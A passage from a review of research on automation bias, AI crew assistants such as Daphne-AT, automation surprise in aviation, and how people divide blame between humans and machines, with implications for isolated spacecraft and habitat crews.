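| Sleep-loss experiment, tested by day | 7 of 16 (44%) |
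| Sleep-loss experiment, awake for over 20 hours | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| The two studies by Bahner and colleagues | 21% and 75% |

The rate at which participants in this table followed bad advice ranged from about one in 20 to three in four, even though most of them did much the same task with a similar aid. No single figure from the table can therefore be used as the rate for operators in general.

The Berlin group tested 32 students by day and again between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake, with the order reversed for half of them. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis late in the second session, so 16 students encountered it by day and 16 at night. The students checked diagnoses more thoroughly at night, although tired people might be expected to save effort by relying on the aid. They spent 22.7 seconds verifying each diagnosis at night, compared with 19.6 by day,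 and opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92%.

At night, the participants rated the work as more effortful and reacted more slowly to the icon for the link with the spacecraft. When the researchers took the aid away, those who had used the fullest version had more trouble going back to manual control at night than by day. The participants seem to have known they were tired and protected the task they thought most important. But one night awake in a laboratory is a mild test. A crew member who has slept badly for three months may no longer feel unusually tired, or may be unable to try harder.

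In this experiment, most of the errors came from not looking. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had opened, on average, only 61.5% of the readings they needed, while the nine who caught it had opened them all. In the first experiment, most of those who went wrong had opened everything. Since the task was nearly the same, the balance between not looking and not noticing can't be a fixed feature of such aids either.

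All of these participants were tested in a laboratory, and most were engineering students. Manzey and colleagues think engineering students are fairly similar to the people who operate such systems, and the participants had trained for hours and passed a test. An astronaut has years of training and knows the equipment far better, which should make contradictory readings stand out more. The participants also had only hours to become reliant on the automation, whereas operators at work would have months or years. Manzey and colleagues say it is difficult to judge how this affected their results, and suspect they understated the loss of manual skill.

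The absence of real danger is harder to account for. A student who sent the wrong repair order had to control a simulated valve for a little longer, whereas a crew member who did so might run short of oxygen. Fear could make people check more carefully, as tiredness apparently did, or it could make them accept the first answer offered. These experiments don't show which would happen. They do establish that trained people, on a task modelled on life support, will quite often follow a wrong diagnosis that they have the information to reject, and that this can happen within a few hours of being told to check.

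### Whether a second person helps

AFIRA's alarm came on for every fault, so the AutoCAMS experiments measured only commission errors. The main experiments on omission errors used a simulated cockpit. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, describes a study of 80 undergraduates in a simplified flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them which button to press.

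In six of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt when a response was needed. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and all but one student followed at least one, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges and map were always accurate and the aid was not.

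As with AFIRA, the aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with about 84% for those without it. Students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so overtrust can't explain why they followed it.

A second person might catch what one person and the aid both miss, and sealed crews usually have someone available. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other shared responsibility for monitoring and also had to work through 75 two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

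Adding a second person had no significant effect on either kind of error. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. If two people had checked each instruction independently, and either could have stopped an error, an error would have got through only when both were fooled. With each person as likely to be fooled as the average crew, that would have happened about 29% of the time, or for fewer than two of the six wrong instructions. An experiment with 48 crews of each size would probably have detected an improvement that large.

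The two were evidently not independent, since they watched the same screen, received the same prompts from the same aid, and both had other work to do. Researchers have also long studied "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort as a member of a group. Two people may together watch a screen less closely than one person would if each assumes the other is watching. Skitka cites an experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone.

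NASA ran a related simulation with professional pilots, and Skitka reports that automation bias persisted there too. Every crew had two members, so the simulation can't show whether they did better than lone pilots would have. But it does make it harder to dismiss the student results as due to inexperience.

The same experiment compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. Only the last group did better, obeying 2.59 wrong instructions on average, against 3.31 for those told that they must verify and 3.84 for those told that they could. Even this training had no effect on omission errors, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect on either kind of error. These results are consistent with Parasuraman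 and Manzey's conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias only if "prevent" means "eliminate", since students who learned about the errors obeyed about a third fewer wrong instructions than those told only that they could verify.

Feeling responsible for the outcome may matter more than having company. In the first cockpit study, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66) and more omission errors (0.44). The 39 participants answered after the event, so the feeling may have followed the behaviour and served to excuse it. Skitka also writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the picture contradictory. But the students had estimated how often the aid failed, and those estimates correlated negatively with their errors. Unless the scale was reversed, students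 who expected more failures made fewer errors, which is much less puzzling and agrees with what happened to the Berlin students who had seen AFIRA fail.

These experiments suggest that a crew could ask one member to diagnose a serious fault from the readings alone, without seeing the aid's answer, and then compare the two diagnoses, though none of the experiments tested this. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, 13 of the 14 students who never saw the wrong diagnosis identified the fault correctly. The check would take crew time, and people working by hand make mistakes on about one in ten ordinary faults. Still, a disagreement would tell the crew that at least one diagnosis was wrong before they ordered the repair.

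### AI assistants, from the laboratory to isolation

Work on crew assistants has since moved towards artificial intelligence, and some of it now takes place outside the laboratory. Daphne-AT, from Texas A&M University, monitors life-support data such as oxygen and carbon dioxide levels in real time. According to Texas A&M Engineering, it alerts the crew when a value leaves its normal range, suggests possible causes and provides procedures for dealing with the problem. The Texas A&M Bioastronautics and Human Performance Lab's *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Treatment during Long Duration Exploration Missions* adds that more advanced versions can take the initiative in a dialogue and explain their recommendations.

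The first test had 12 participants, all graduate students at the university. They worked in a virtual-reality model of HERA (Human Exploration Research Analog), a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews live during simulated missions. Each student dealt with five faults with Daphne-AT and five without it. With the assistant, they resolved more faults in less time and reported a lower mental workload. Their overall situation awareness did not change significantly. Based on the laboratory tests, Josan (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, expected Daphne-AT to be a valuable tool for crews working without ground support, especially in time-critical tasks.

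The team then tested Daphne-AT in HERA itself, where eight four-person crews of NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals lived for 45 days each. This time Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long the crews took to resolve faults.

Daniel Selva, who leads the project, attributes part of the change to training and experience. He points out that researchers can simulate only a limited number of faults, and that the HERA crews had more time with the assistant and more chances to practise. That is plausible, and if experienced people can deal with familiar faults without much help, an assistant is mainly useful to them for unfamiliar ones. Its designers have had the least opportunity to test it on those faults, and the crew is least able to tell whether it is right about them.

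The small sample may also explain part of the result. In another HERA study, 16 crew members planned a working day, half of them with scheduling aids. Those with the aids finished 20% faster and broke 33% fewer scheduling rules, but even differences that large were not statistically significant. Both a null result from a few crews and a good result from 12 students are weak evidence about whether an assistant will help astronauts.

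Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, reports trust scores from a standard questionnaire for the 12 laboratory participants and for 16 people on four of the HERA missions. The laboratory group averaged 30.67. The HERA participants averaged 25.95 after working alone and 30.60 after working as a crew of four. These scores are weak evidence that isolation or expertise makes people more sceptical, or that company reassures them, because the standard errors are about three points each. The gap between the laboratory score and the lower HERA score is 4.7 points, only a little more than the uncertainty in the gap itself, so it could easily be due to chance. If the difference between working alone and working together is real, it matters because a crew that trusts its assistant more as a group might check it less, and Skitka's pairs gained nothing from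 working together.

To measure over-reliance, experimenters have to include wrong diagnoses among right ones and record who follows the wrong ones, as the Berlin group did. Resolution times and trust scores don't measure it, because a crew could have the same times and scores whether it caught all of the assistant's errors or none.

A more recent isolation experiment is closer to the situation of a distant crew. In the Austrian Space Forum's *AMADEE-24 Science Series Staying Alive* (2024), the crew of a simulated mission performed a task under four conditions: with no help, with an AI chatbot, with a support centre whose messages took ten minutes to arrive, and with both the chatbot and the support centre. The researchers compared performance and asked the crew what they thought of each kind of help. The fourth condition is the most relevant to over-reliance because the two sources may disagree.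 The crew would then have to decide which to believe, and may already have acted on the chatbot's fluent answer while waiting for the support centre's.

Newer assistants, such as chatbots and Daphne-AT, also differ from AFIRA in how they can present a diagnosis, which could change the Berlin results in either direction. AFIRA displayed one diagnosis with no indication of doubt, while a newer assistant can give reasons or estimate how likely it is to be right. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, had people work with an AI agent in two sessions, one with bare diagnoses and one with explanations, and measured performance, trust, workload and situation awareness. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, ran a randomised experiment with uncertain diagnoses.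 In one of its two sessions, Daphne attached a rough verbal likelihood to each diagnosis.

A label such as "likely" or "unlikely" could help with incomplete checking by showing people when the assistant is unsure and they should open the readings, and when they can skip them. This works only if the labels are accurate. If the assistant is confident but wrong, people would be steered away from the readings that could expose the mistake. A paragraph of explanation may not help people like the three students who looked at a low nitrogen flow and reported a normal one, because they may look at the explanation without taking it in either.

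## Automation surprise

In the AutoCAMS experiments, some students believed the aid when it was wrong. Crews can also suspect a machine that is working as its designers intended. This can begin with an automation surprise, which occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect, whether or not it has malfunctioned.

The usual reference for the term is a handbook chapter by Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997), *Automation surprises*. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) credits that chapter with the idea that an aircraft's automation can surprise the crew by what it does or fails to do. Woods and Sarter list the questions pilots ask when this happens, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

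An automation surprise depends on what the operator expected as well as on what the machine did, whereas a malfunction concerns the machine alone. In a malfunction, some part or program doesn't do what it was designed to do. This can happen without surprising anyone, as when a pump fails and nobody notices for a week.

A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds to the same input, and a mode error is an action that would suit one mode but is taken when the system is in another. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, attributes mode errors to both a person who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently in different modes, rather than to human error or machine failure alone. Mode errors often lead to surprises, but operators can also be surprised when they haven't touched the controls.

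The startle reflex is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. It can occur without surprise, as when an alarm test startles a crew that knew it was coming. A pressure reading that drifts the wrong way for an hour can surprise the crew without startling anyone. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) treat startle and surprise as distinct responses in their study of simulated flights, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*.

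### How a correct machine surprises its crew

Operators predict what a machine will do from a mental model of how it works and what state it is in. The machine acts on its actual mode, its programmed rules and its sensor readings. An error in the operator's model stays hidden as long as the machine behaves as predicted. Woods and Sarter write that a mismatch can arise when the operator enters something wrong, or when the system changes mode by itself because of earlier inputs, its internal logic or outside conditions. Crews usually notice the mismatch when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. By then they may have little time to recover.

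Suppose a small habitat has a pressure controller with two modes. In Normal mode it keeps the cabin near 100 kilopascals, adding gas when the pressure drops below 99 and venting to space when it passes 101. In Airlock mode, used for spacewalks, it does nothing while the pressure is between 95 and 105. At 8 a.m. the crew select Airlock mode and pump the airlock's air into the cabin to avoid wasting it, raising the cabin pressure to 103. Airlock mode ends automatically after six hours, a rule the crew learned in training but have forgotten. The spacewalk runs late, and at 2 p.m. the controller returns to Normal mode and opens the vent until the pressure is back at 100.

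The people inside hear a hiss and watch the pressure fall while two colleagues are outside. In a cabin of 100 cubic metres, they lose about 3.5 kilograms of air that they had meant to put back in the airlock. The sensor, controller and valve have all worked correctly, although the crew could reasonably suspect a leak, a stuck valve or a faulty controller, any of which could look much like this. The crew's expectation had been wrong since the morning, but for six hours they could see no sign of it. Anyone who now pumps more air into the cabin, believing that Airlock mode will keep it there, is making a mode error, and the controller will vent that air too.

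Woods and Sarter argue that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has gaps, and the automation gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions are present in the habitat.

*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* describes a real equivalent in airliners. During a descent, the vertical navigation system can follow a programmed path or hold a speed. An unexpected tailwind makes the aircraft speed up and drift above the path. If the system can't keep the aircraft within 150 feet of the path without letting it speed up further, it switches to holding speed. The aircraft then departs from the descent the pilots programmed, often while they are busy preparing to land, even though the software has followed its rules.

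### How often pilots report it

For *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, meaning it was somewhere, or doing something, it shouldn't have been. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex control modes and on duty periods of more than eight hours.

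The survey reached pilots through their union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. It asked them to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017), which analysed part of the same survey, reports that only one of the surprises led to aircraft damage. Many were slight. One pilot described programming a new approach while already flying one, which can make the aircraft turn back towards the start. The pilot understood why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one in every 110 flights. That estimate depends on volunteers' memories, and pilots with a story to tell may have been more willing to answer.

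In June 2021, 145 pilots answered the Brazilian survey on mode confusion, in which the crew believe the automation is in a different mode from the one it is in. This is only one form of automation surprise, so it should be reported less often than automation surprise as a whole. The pilots reported an average of 2.01 episodes in the previous year, with a margin of error of 0.40, and a third reported none. The researchers recruited them through an association for staff of the airline Gol and through crew message groups, and 81% flew the Boeing 737. Respondents chose from ranges such as "1 to 3", so the average is less exact than its decimals suggest. The year covered also fell during the pandemic, when airlines flew much less.

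Both surveys suggest that an airline pilot meets a few such events a year and that most do no harm. Neither survey could count the mismatches that pilots didn't notice, because both relied on pilots' own reports.

### Where the surprises came from

To find out what causes surprises, Trippe and Mauro (*Understanding Automation Surprise*, 2015) searched a US incident database for airline crews' reports from 2012 that mentioned the autopilot or related equipment. Of the 558 reports they retrieved, 234 described a surprise, and they could identify the trigger in 213 cases. In 64% of the 234, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed, which fits Woods and Sarter's claim that people detect the gap from the machine's behaviour.

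| Source of the surprise | Share of 213 cases |
|---|---|
| Pilots' actions | 66% |
| The autoflight system (autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computers) | 16% |
| Other aircraft systems, including sensors | 8% |
| Weather and other outside conditions | 7% |
| Other | 3% |

Most of the pilots' actions had an outside trigger, so the table does not show that two-thirds of surprises were the pilots' fault. In 52% of all their actions, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in 20% they were coping with an equipment problem. Only 28% had no outside trigger. Equipment played a part in about 37% of the surprises, counting both these equipment problems and the cases that came directly from the aircraft's systems.

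The source also varied with the kind of surprise. Equipment triggered eight of the ten unexpected autopilot disconnections, while pilots' actions triggered all 11 losses of programmed route data whose source was known. These groups are small, but the difference suggests that an investigator should not apply one overall percentage to every event.

The equipment figures are also less certain than they look. Trippe and Mauro say that when pilots blamed a malfunction, their reports rarely contained enough information to confirm it. Many pilots had called maintenance, but few reported what the engineers found. Because reporting is voluntary, the sample also probably overrepresents events that seemed worth reporting.

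Pilots often can't explain a surprise even when the automation has worked properly. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe described such events to airline pilots, asked them to list as many possible causes as they could, and analysed 178 questionnaires. In one event, the aircraft was climbing to a selected altitude when the pilot set a lower one, and it then kept climbing without levelling off. The automation had already begun to capture the original altitude and was no longer responding to new inputs. Of the 89 pilots who considered this event, 49% gave only acceptable explanations and 42% gave no acceptable ones.

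The share of pilots who gave only acceptable explanations ranged from 83%, for an aircraft that overshot the radio beam guiding it to the runway, to 21%, for one that missed its programmed altitudes during a descent. A pilot flying by hand could overshoot the beam for the same reasons, but the descent depended on calculations that the computer didn't display. More experienced pilots did no better, although the captains averaged nearly 23 years of flying and the first officers about seven. A pilot who can't think of a legitimate reason for what the aircraft did could easily conclude that something is broken.

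None of these studies covers spacecraft or submarine crews, so they give no rate for closed environments. Aviation rates could be too high or too low for these crews. In the incident reports, 55% of surprises came during arrival and approach and 13% during cruise. Life support mostly runs steadily, which is more like cruise, so surprises might be rare and cluster around maintenance, spacewalks and other changes of routine. But crews would have little practice with seldom-used modes, and ground staff might change a setting without the crew realising. To estimate a rate, someone would have to log surprises as they occurred, along with the number of mode changes and hours of operation.

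### Two explanations

Researchers disagree about why the operator's model of the machine diverges from its behaviour. One explanation focuses on the individual's attention. As de Boer and Dekker describe Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a long period without contradictory feedback makes people trust the automation too much and attend to it too little. They lose track of the situation and are then surprised. On this view, the remedy is to make people more resistant to complacency and automation bias.

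*Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) explains surprise through how people interpret complex situations. A pilot's current understanding, or "frame", guides what to expect and where to look. Surprise occurs when an observation doesn't fit the frame, and the pilot then has to question, adjust or replace it. No pilot can hold a full model of a modern airliner's systems, so pilots use simplified ones, which work well until an unusual combination of events exposes what the models leave out.

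In the habitat, the attentional explanation would be that the crew stopped checking the mode display. The sense-making explanation would be that they naturally assumed Airlock mode was active because a spacewalk was still going on, and nothing prompted them to question it. Both could be true at once, but more frequent checks would help with the first problem and a countdown to the end of Airlock mode would help with the second. Trippe and Mauro similarly recommend that aircraft displays show what the automation is going to do.

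Rankin and colleagues based their account on interviews with 20 pilots, 14 of them instructors or examiners, who described 48 surprises. The pilots had struggled with subtle cues, uncertainty about the automation, competing goals and lack of time. The researchers treat these stories as approximate and draw no statistics from them, so the interviews help develop the explanation but don't test it. They also cite an experiment by Casner and colleagues (2013), in which pilots dealt quickly with abnormal events in a familiar training scenario but failed to recognise similar events in a different context. The pilots already knew how to respond, so expectation seems to have mattered.

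Evidence that the sense-making approach improves training is still weak. In the preprint *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, Mohrmann and Field (2026) found that their training increased behaviours related to planning for contingencies. Several behaviours were also associated with better performance, but those associations did not hold after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

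### Testing the explanations against pilots' reports

De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare the two explanations. They derived three predictions from each and checked them against what pilots said about their most recent surprise.

| Question | Attentional prediction | Sense-making prediction | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall? | Yes, considerably | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a fall in the upper half of the scale |
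| Who or what noticed the problem? | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | The pilot 89%, an alarm 7%, a colleague 5% |
| What caused the surprise? | Too much trust, or poor awareness of the situation | Too little knowledge of the automation | System malfunction 63%, wrong input 24%, lack of knowledge 19%, with too much trust and poor awareness named less often by the paper's count |

They concluded that the sense-making explanation fitted better on all three questions. Their statistical tests on trust and on who noticed the problem show only that the answers were not spread evenly across the categories, which neither explanation had predicted. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether the two explanations really make different predictions.

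In the AutoCAMS experiment, trust fell sharply after the aid's first wrong diagnosis. This result hardly applies to automation surprise among airline pilots. A pilot who realises that the aircraft did what it had been set to do has no reason to trust it less, and a pilot who has several surprises a year is rarely experiencing the first one.

The result on who noticed is partly due to the wording of the question, because asking pilots when they last exclaimed "What is it doing now?" invites them to recall events they noticed themselves. In the American incident reports, air traffic control detected the problem before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20% of cases overall and in 69% of deviations from course. It is also unclear whether the attentional explanation predicts that a colleague would catch the problem, since Parasuraman and Manzey's own review found automation bias in teams.

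Neither explanation predicted the most common answer about causes, which was that the system had malfunctioned. De Boer and Dekker reinterpret this answer as a lack of understanding. They point out that "malfunction" can mean a broken part, a design that doesn't do what its designers wanted, or a correct system that the pilot has misunderstood. They argue that misunderstanding is the most likely of these because airliners have to meet strict certification requirements.

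That argument is incomplete, because surprises are rare too. Suppose malfunctions surprise pilots on one flight in 300 and misunderstandings on one in 175. Together they would produce about one surprise in every 110 flights, as in the Dutch survey, and malfunctions would account for more than a third of them. Those two rates are invented, but they show why a low malfunction rate per flight isn't enough to determine what caused a particular surprise. In the American reports, the aircraft's systems were apparently the source in 24% of cases. Some of the Dutch pilots who named a malfunction were probably mistaken, but assuming that all of them misunderstood the system goes too far.

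The percentages also make over-trust look less common than it was. Pilots named too much trust or complacency in 38 cases. The paper gives this as 12%, which is a share of the 315 reasons pilots gave, but its 63% for malfunction is a share of the 180 surprises. As a share of surprises, over-trust was 21%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots named over-trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, the cause that the sense-making explanation predicted. The Brazilian pilots, answering a similar questionnaire, most often named high workload and poor awareness of modes (41 mentions each), ahead of lack of knowledge (30) and malfunction (27).

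All these answers depend on pilots knowing why they were surprised. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) watched pilots handle disturbances to their flight path in a simulator. The pilots generally completed the scenario but rarely diagnosed what had gone wrong, because they lacked the time or the knowledge. If real flights are similar, many of the causes pilots gave in the surveys are guesses they made afterwards. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports have limits. For example, pilots may protect their self-esteem by remembering that they solved the problem themselves, though De Boer and Dekker consider this slightly far-fetched.

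Most of the pilots surveyed did not describe their own surprises as complacency, but the survey can't show that they were right. A stronger test would record what the displays showed and where the pilots looked, stop the simulation at the moment of surprise, and ask the pilots which mode they thought was active and why. The Berlin group did something similar when they stopped AutoCAMS and questioned students about the readings.

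### Which one was wrong

A surprise shows that the machine's behaviour doesn't match the operator's model of it, but not which of the two is wrong. In the invented habitat, any of these reasons could explain the hiss the crew hears.

| Why the vent opened | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Airlock mode ended after six hours, and the crew had forgotten the limit | The crew's expectation |
| The crew's written procedure gave the limit as eight hours | The procedure |
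| Designers set a six-hour limit although spacewalks often last seven | The design, even though every part worked |
| A software error ended Airlock mode early | The controller |
| The sensor read 106 kilopascals when the cabin was at 103 | The sensor; the controller responded correctly to a false reading |

"The controller vented when it shouldn't have" mixes an observation with a judgment. A crew member could instead report that the vent opened at two o'clock and that they believed the controller was in Airlock mode. That report could be true in every row of the table, and it records what the crew member believed before they learned what happened. Their certainty about the mode is weak evidence that they were right, since someone who had forgotten the six-hour limit would be just as certain.

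Woods and Sarter object to explanations in which either an "electronic box" or a "human box" has failed. They prefer to treat a surprise as a breakdown in coordination between people and technology. This view fits the misleading procedure and the badly chosen limit, where blaming the crew or the controller would leave the cause in place. It fits the faulty sensor less well, because someone would still have to find and replace the sensor even if better coordination helped the crew spot the false reading sooner.

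## When people blame the machine and when they blame the operator

In the invented habitat, the pressure controller vented the crew's air because Airlock mode ended after six hours. A crew member who says "the controller did it" might mean that the controller caused the loss, that it malfunctioned, or that it is to blame. The controller did cause the loss, since the cabin would have kept its air if the vent had stayed shut, but it didn't malfunction, because the six-hour limit was part of its design. The blame more likely lies with the designers who chose the limit and the crew members who forgot it.

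Many psychology experiments have tested how people divide blame between humans and machines, and their results conflict. None involved a crew in a closed environment. Most asked members of the public about invented car crashes, so they are better evidence of how outsiders would judge a crew than of how a crew would judge its equipment.

### Cause, malfunction and blame

Malfunction, causation and blame each require different evidence. A carbon dioxide sensor that nobody is using can malfunction without causing anything. A scrubber that breaks down two years after its replacement date has malfunctioned and caused the bad air, but the fault may lie with whoever postponed the replacement. To show a malfunction, investigators must compare what the machine did with what it was designed to do. Establishing causation requires showing what would have happened otherwise. Blame also requires a standard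 of conduct that someone failed to meet.

People often use the word "blame" without separating cause from fault. Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, interviewed 29 male computer science students about two computer errors, one that gave a cancer patient too much radiation and one that rejected a qualified job applicant. About a fifth of the students consistently blamed the computer, and it made no significant difference whether a person was overseeing it. Of their reasons for blaming the computer, 96% referred to its part in the events that led to the harm. When students blamed people, 80% of the reasons referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. The students who blamed the computer seem to have meant mainly that it was a cause. No condition had more than six of these students, however, so this is limited evidence for a general claim.

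In the six studies in *Crossed Wires*, participants tended to assign responsibility and blame to an artefact that violated a norm. The evidence suggested that they used these words in a broadly normative sense that was not distinctively moral. Someone who blames a pump in this sense may mean only that it didn't do what it was supposed to do, which is close to saying that it malfunctioned. People who are asked "how much is the machine to blame?" on a questionnaire can therefore interpret the question in several ways. A crew's log can be ambiguous in the same way, and if ground staff read "scrubber to blame" as a report of a malfunction, they may send a replacement for a machine that works.

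### Whether a machine can deserve blame

Philosophers also dispute whether blaming a machine makes sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), under most accounts a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it causally, could consider the consequences, and were free to act otherwise. A scrubber can contribute causally to an outcome, but it can't consider the consequences or freely act otherwise.

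More sophisticated systems are harder to classify. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that a computer could be responsible if it could reflect on its own beliefs and desires, as the fictional HAL 9000 does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Some critics reply that punishing computers is pointless because they cannot suffer, and others that computers don't understand the information they process. As a compromise, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders propose that a machine can be accountable without being responsible. People could modify or delete a machine that behaves badly, much as they correct a dog without thinking it morally responsible. Deborah Johnson objects that treating machines as moral agents draws attention away from the people who design and deploy them.

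Her objection matters in practice even to someone who thinks a machine could, in principle, deserve blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The machine did malfunction, because its software contained errors. But its makers had also tested it inadequately, exaggerated its reliability and given it a poor interface, and accident reports were not followed up properly. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the case, concluded that it was hard to blame any one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Blaming the machine would avoid that difficulty, but it would leave the testing and the handling of accident reports unchanged.

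### When people blame the machine more

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave people short stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash. Some participants read about human drivers and others about automated cars making the same mistakes. In both studies, with 198 and 317 participants, people blamed the automated cars more overall than the human drivers and rated them as more of a cause of the crash.

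The researchers expected blame to depend on the kind of situation. A computer may react faster than a person when a drunk pedestrian steps into the road, but it may struggle with something unfamiliar, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Participants did blame drivers less for mistakes in difficult situations. In the second study, the average blame, summed over five stories, was 367 for simple situations, 306 for novel ones and 234 for complex ones. But participants blamed machines more than drivers in novel and complex situations, while the result for simple ones was inconclusive.

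The situation affected blame much more than whether the driver was a machine. Judging from the reported test statistics, the situation accounted for roughly 28% of the variation in blame in the second study, and the type of driver for roughly 2%. Franklin and colleagues accept that the effect of driver type may look small, but argue that news coverage and social influence would magnify it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

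Participants thought a mistake was more likely when the driver was a machine, which rules out the explanation that people think machines drive better and so are more disappointed when they crash. People may hold machines to a higher standard. Participants who trusted automated cars more did blame them slightly more, but trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

Liu and Du (2021) found a similar asymmetry when a human and an automated system shared control. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports that their participants judged a crash caused by the automation more harshly than an equally severe one caused by a human. They blamed the automation and its designers more, and thought the victims deserved more compensation.

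### When people blame the machine less

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. In their stories, a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The primary driver drove, while the secondary driver monitored and could override the primary. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

In one kind of story, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly steered into the pedestrian. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the driver who made the mistake scored about 64 points higher than the other driver. Whether a driver was human or machine made no reliable difference.

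In the other kind of case, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. Participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. The gap arose because the machine's rating dropped when its partner was human, although its behaviour was the same. Machine drivers averaged 68 when both drivers were machines, but with a human partner they averaged 57 as primary driver and 53 as secondary driver.

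The difference was much smaller in the sample most like the general public.

| Study | Participants and material | Extra blame for the human when both erred (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online volunteers, short stories | 16.9 |
| 2 | Online volunteers, short stories | 17.5 |
| 3 | Online volunteers, a choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | Online volunteers, realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
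| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US population, realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

All five differences are statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is well supported for these stories. But a gap of 2.6 points is weak support for Awad and colleagues' warning that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers. As they note, real cases involve stronger influences, such as emotional details and press coverage. Those influences could widen the gap or reverse it.

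### Which differences between the designs matter

The experiments differ in how many drivers made a mistake, which partly explains their conflicting results. In Franklin's scenarios only one driver made a mistake, and Liu and Du compared crashes caused by one party or the other. Participants blamed the human clearly more than the machine only in Awad's stories where both drivers made a mistake.

Having a second driver to blame doesn't fully explain why the machine's rating fell. Participants rated each driver separately, so the scores didn't have to add up to 100, and two machines that both failed still averaged 68. In another of the studies, a single machine in a fully automated car scored 75.6. Having any partner may therefore reduce a machine's blame a little, and having a human partner seems to reduce it further.

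The number of mistakes also can't explain why Liu and Du found that people blamed automation more for a single error, while Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) adds evidence for Awad's finding. Its three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently. In the first two studies, participants blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that conformed, and this effect was no different for humans and machines. In the third, more blame for one agent went with less for the other, regardless of which was the machine. Other studies could miss an effect as small as Franklin's, so finding no difference doesn't prove that none exists.

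Supervision may matter. Neither agent in Meier's stories was in charge of the other, whereas one of Awad's drivers always had the job of correcting the other's mistakes. People could reasonably expect more of a human supervisor than of an independent human colleague. Awad's results give this idea little support. When both drivers failed, being the secondary driver lowered a driver's rating by about seven points in one study and changed it by less than two points in the other four. But in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one.

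Whether people judged the drivers separately or together may matter too. Franklin's participants saw only human drivers or only machines, while Awad's rated both drivers in the same crash. Someone who finds a machine's mistake inexcusable on its own may still blame the machine less when also judging a human who should have stopped it. None of these experiments varied only this factor, so the explanation remains a guess.

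All the participants in these studies were outsiders who had never used the machine they were judging. In every study, what an agent did affected blame more than whether it was human. In Awad's study, making the only mistake raised a driver's blame by about 64 points, while being human raised it by about two.

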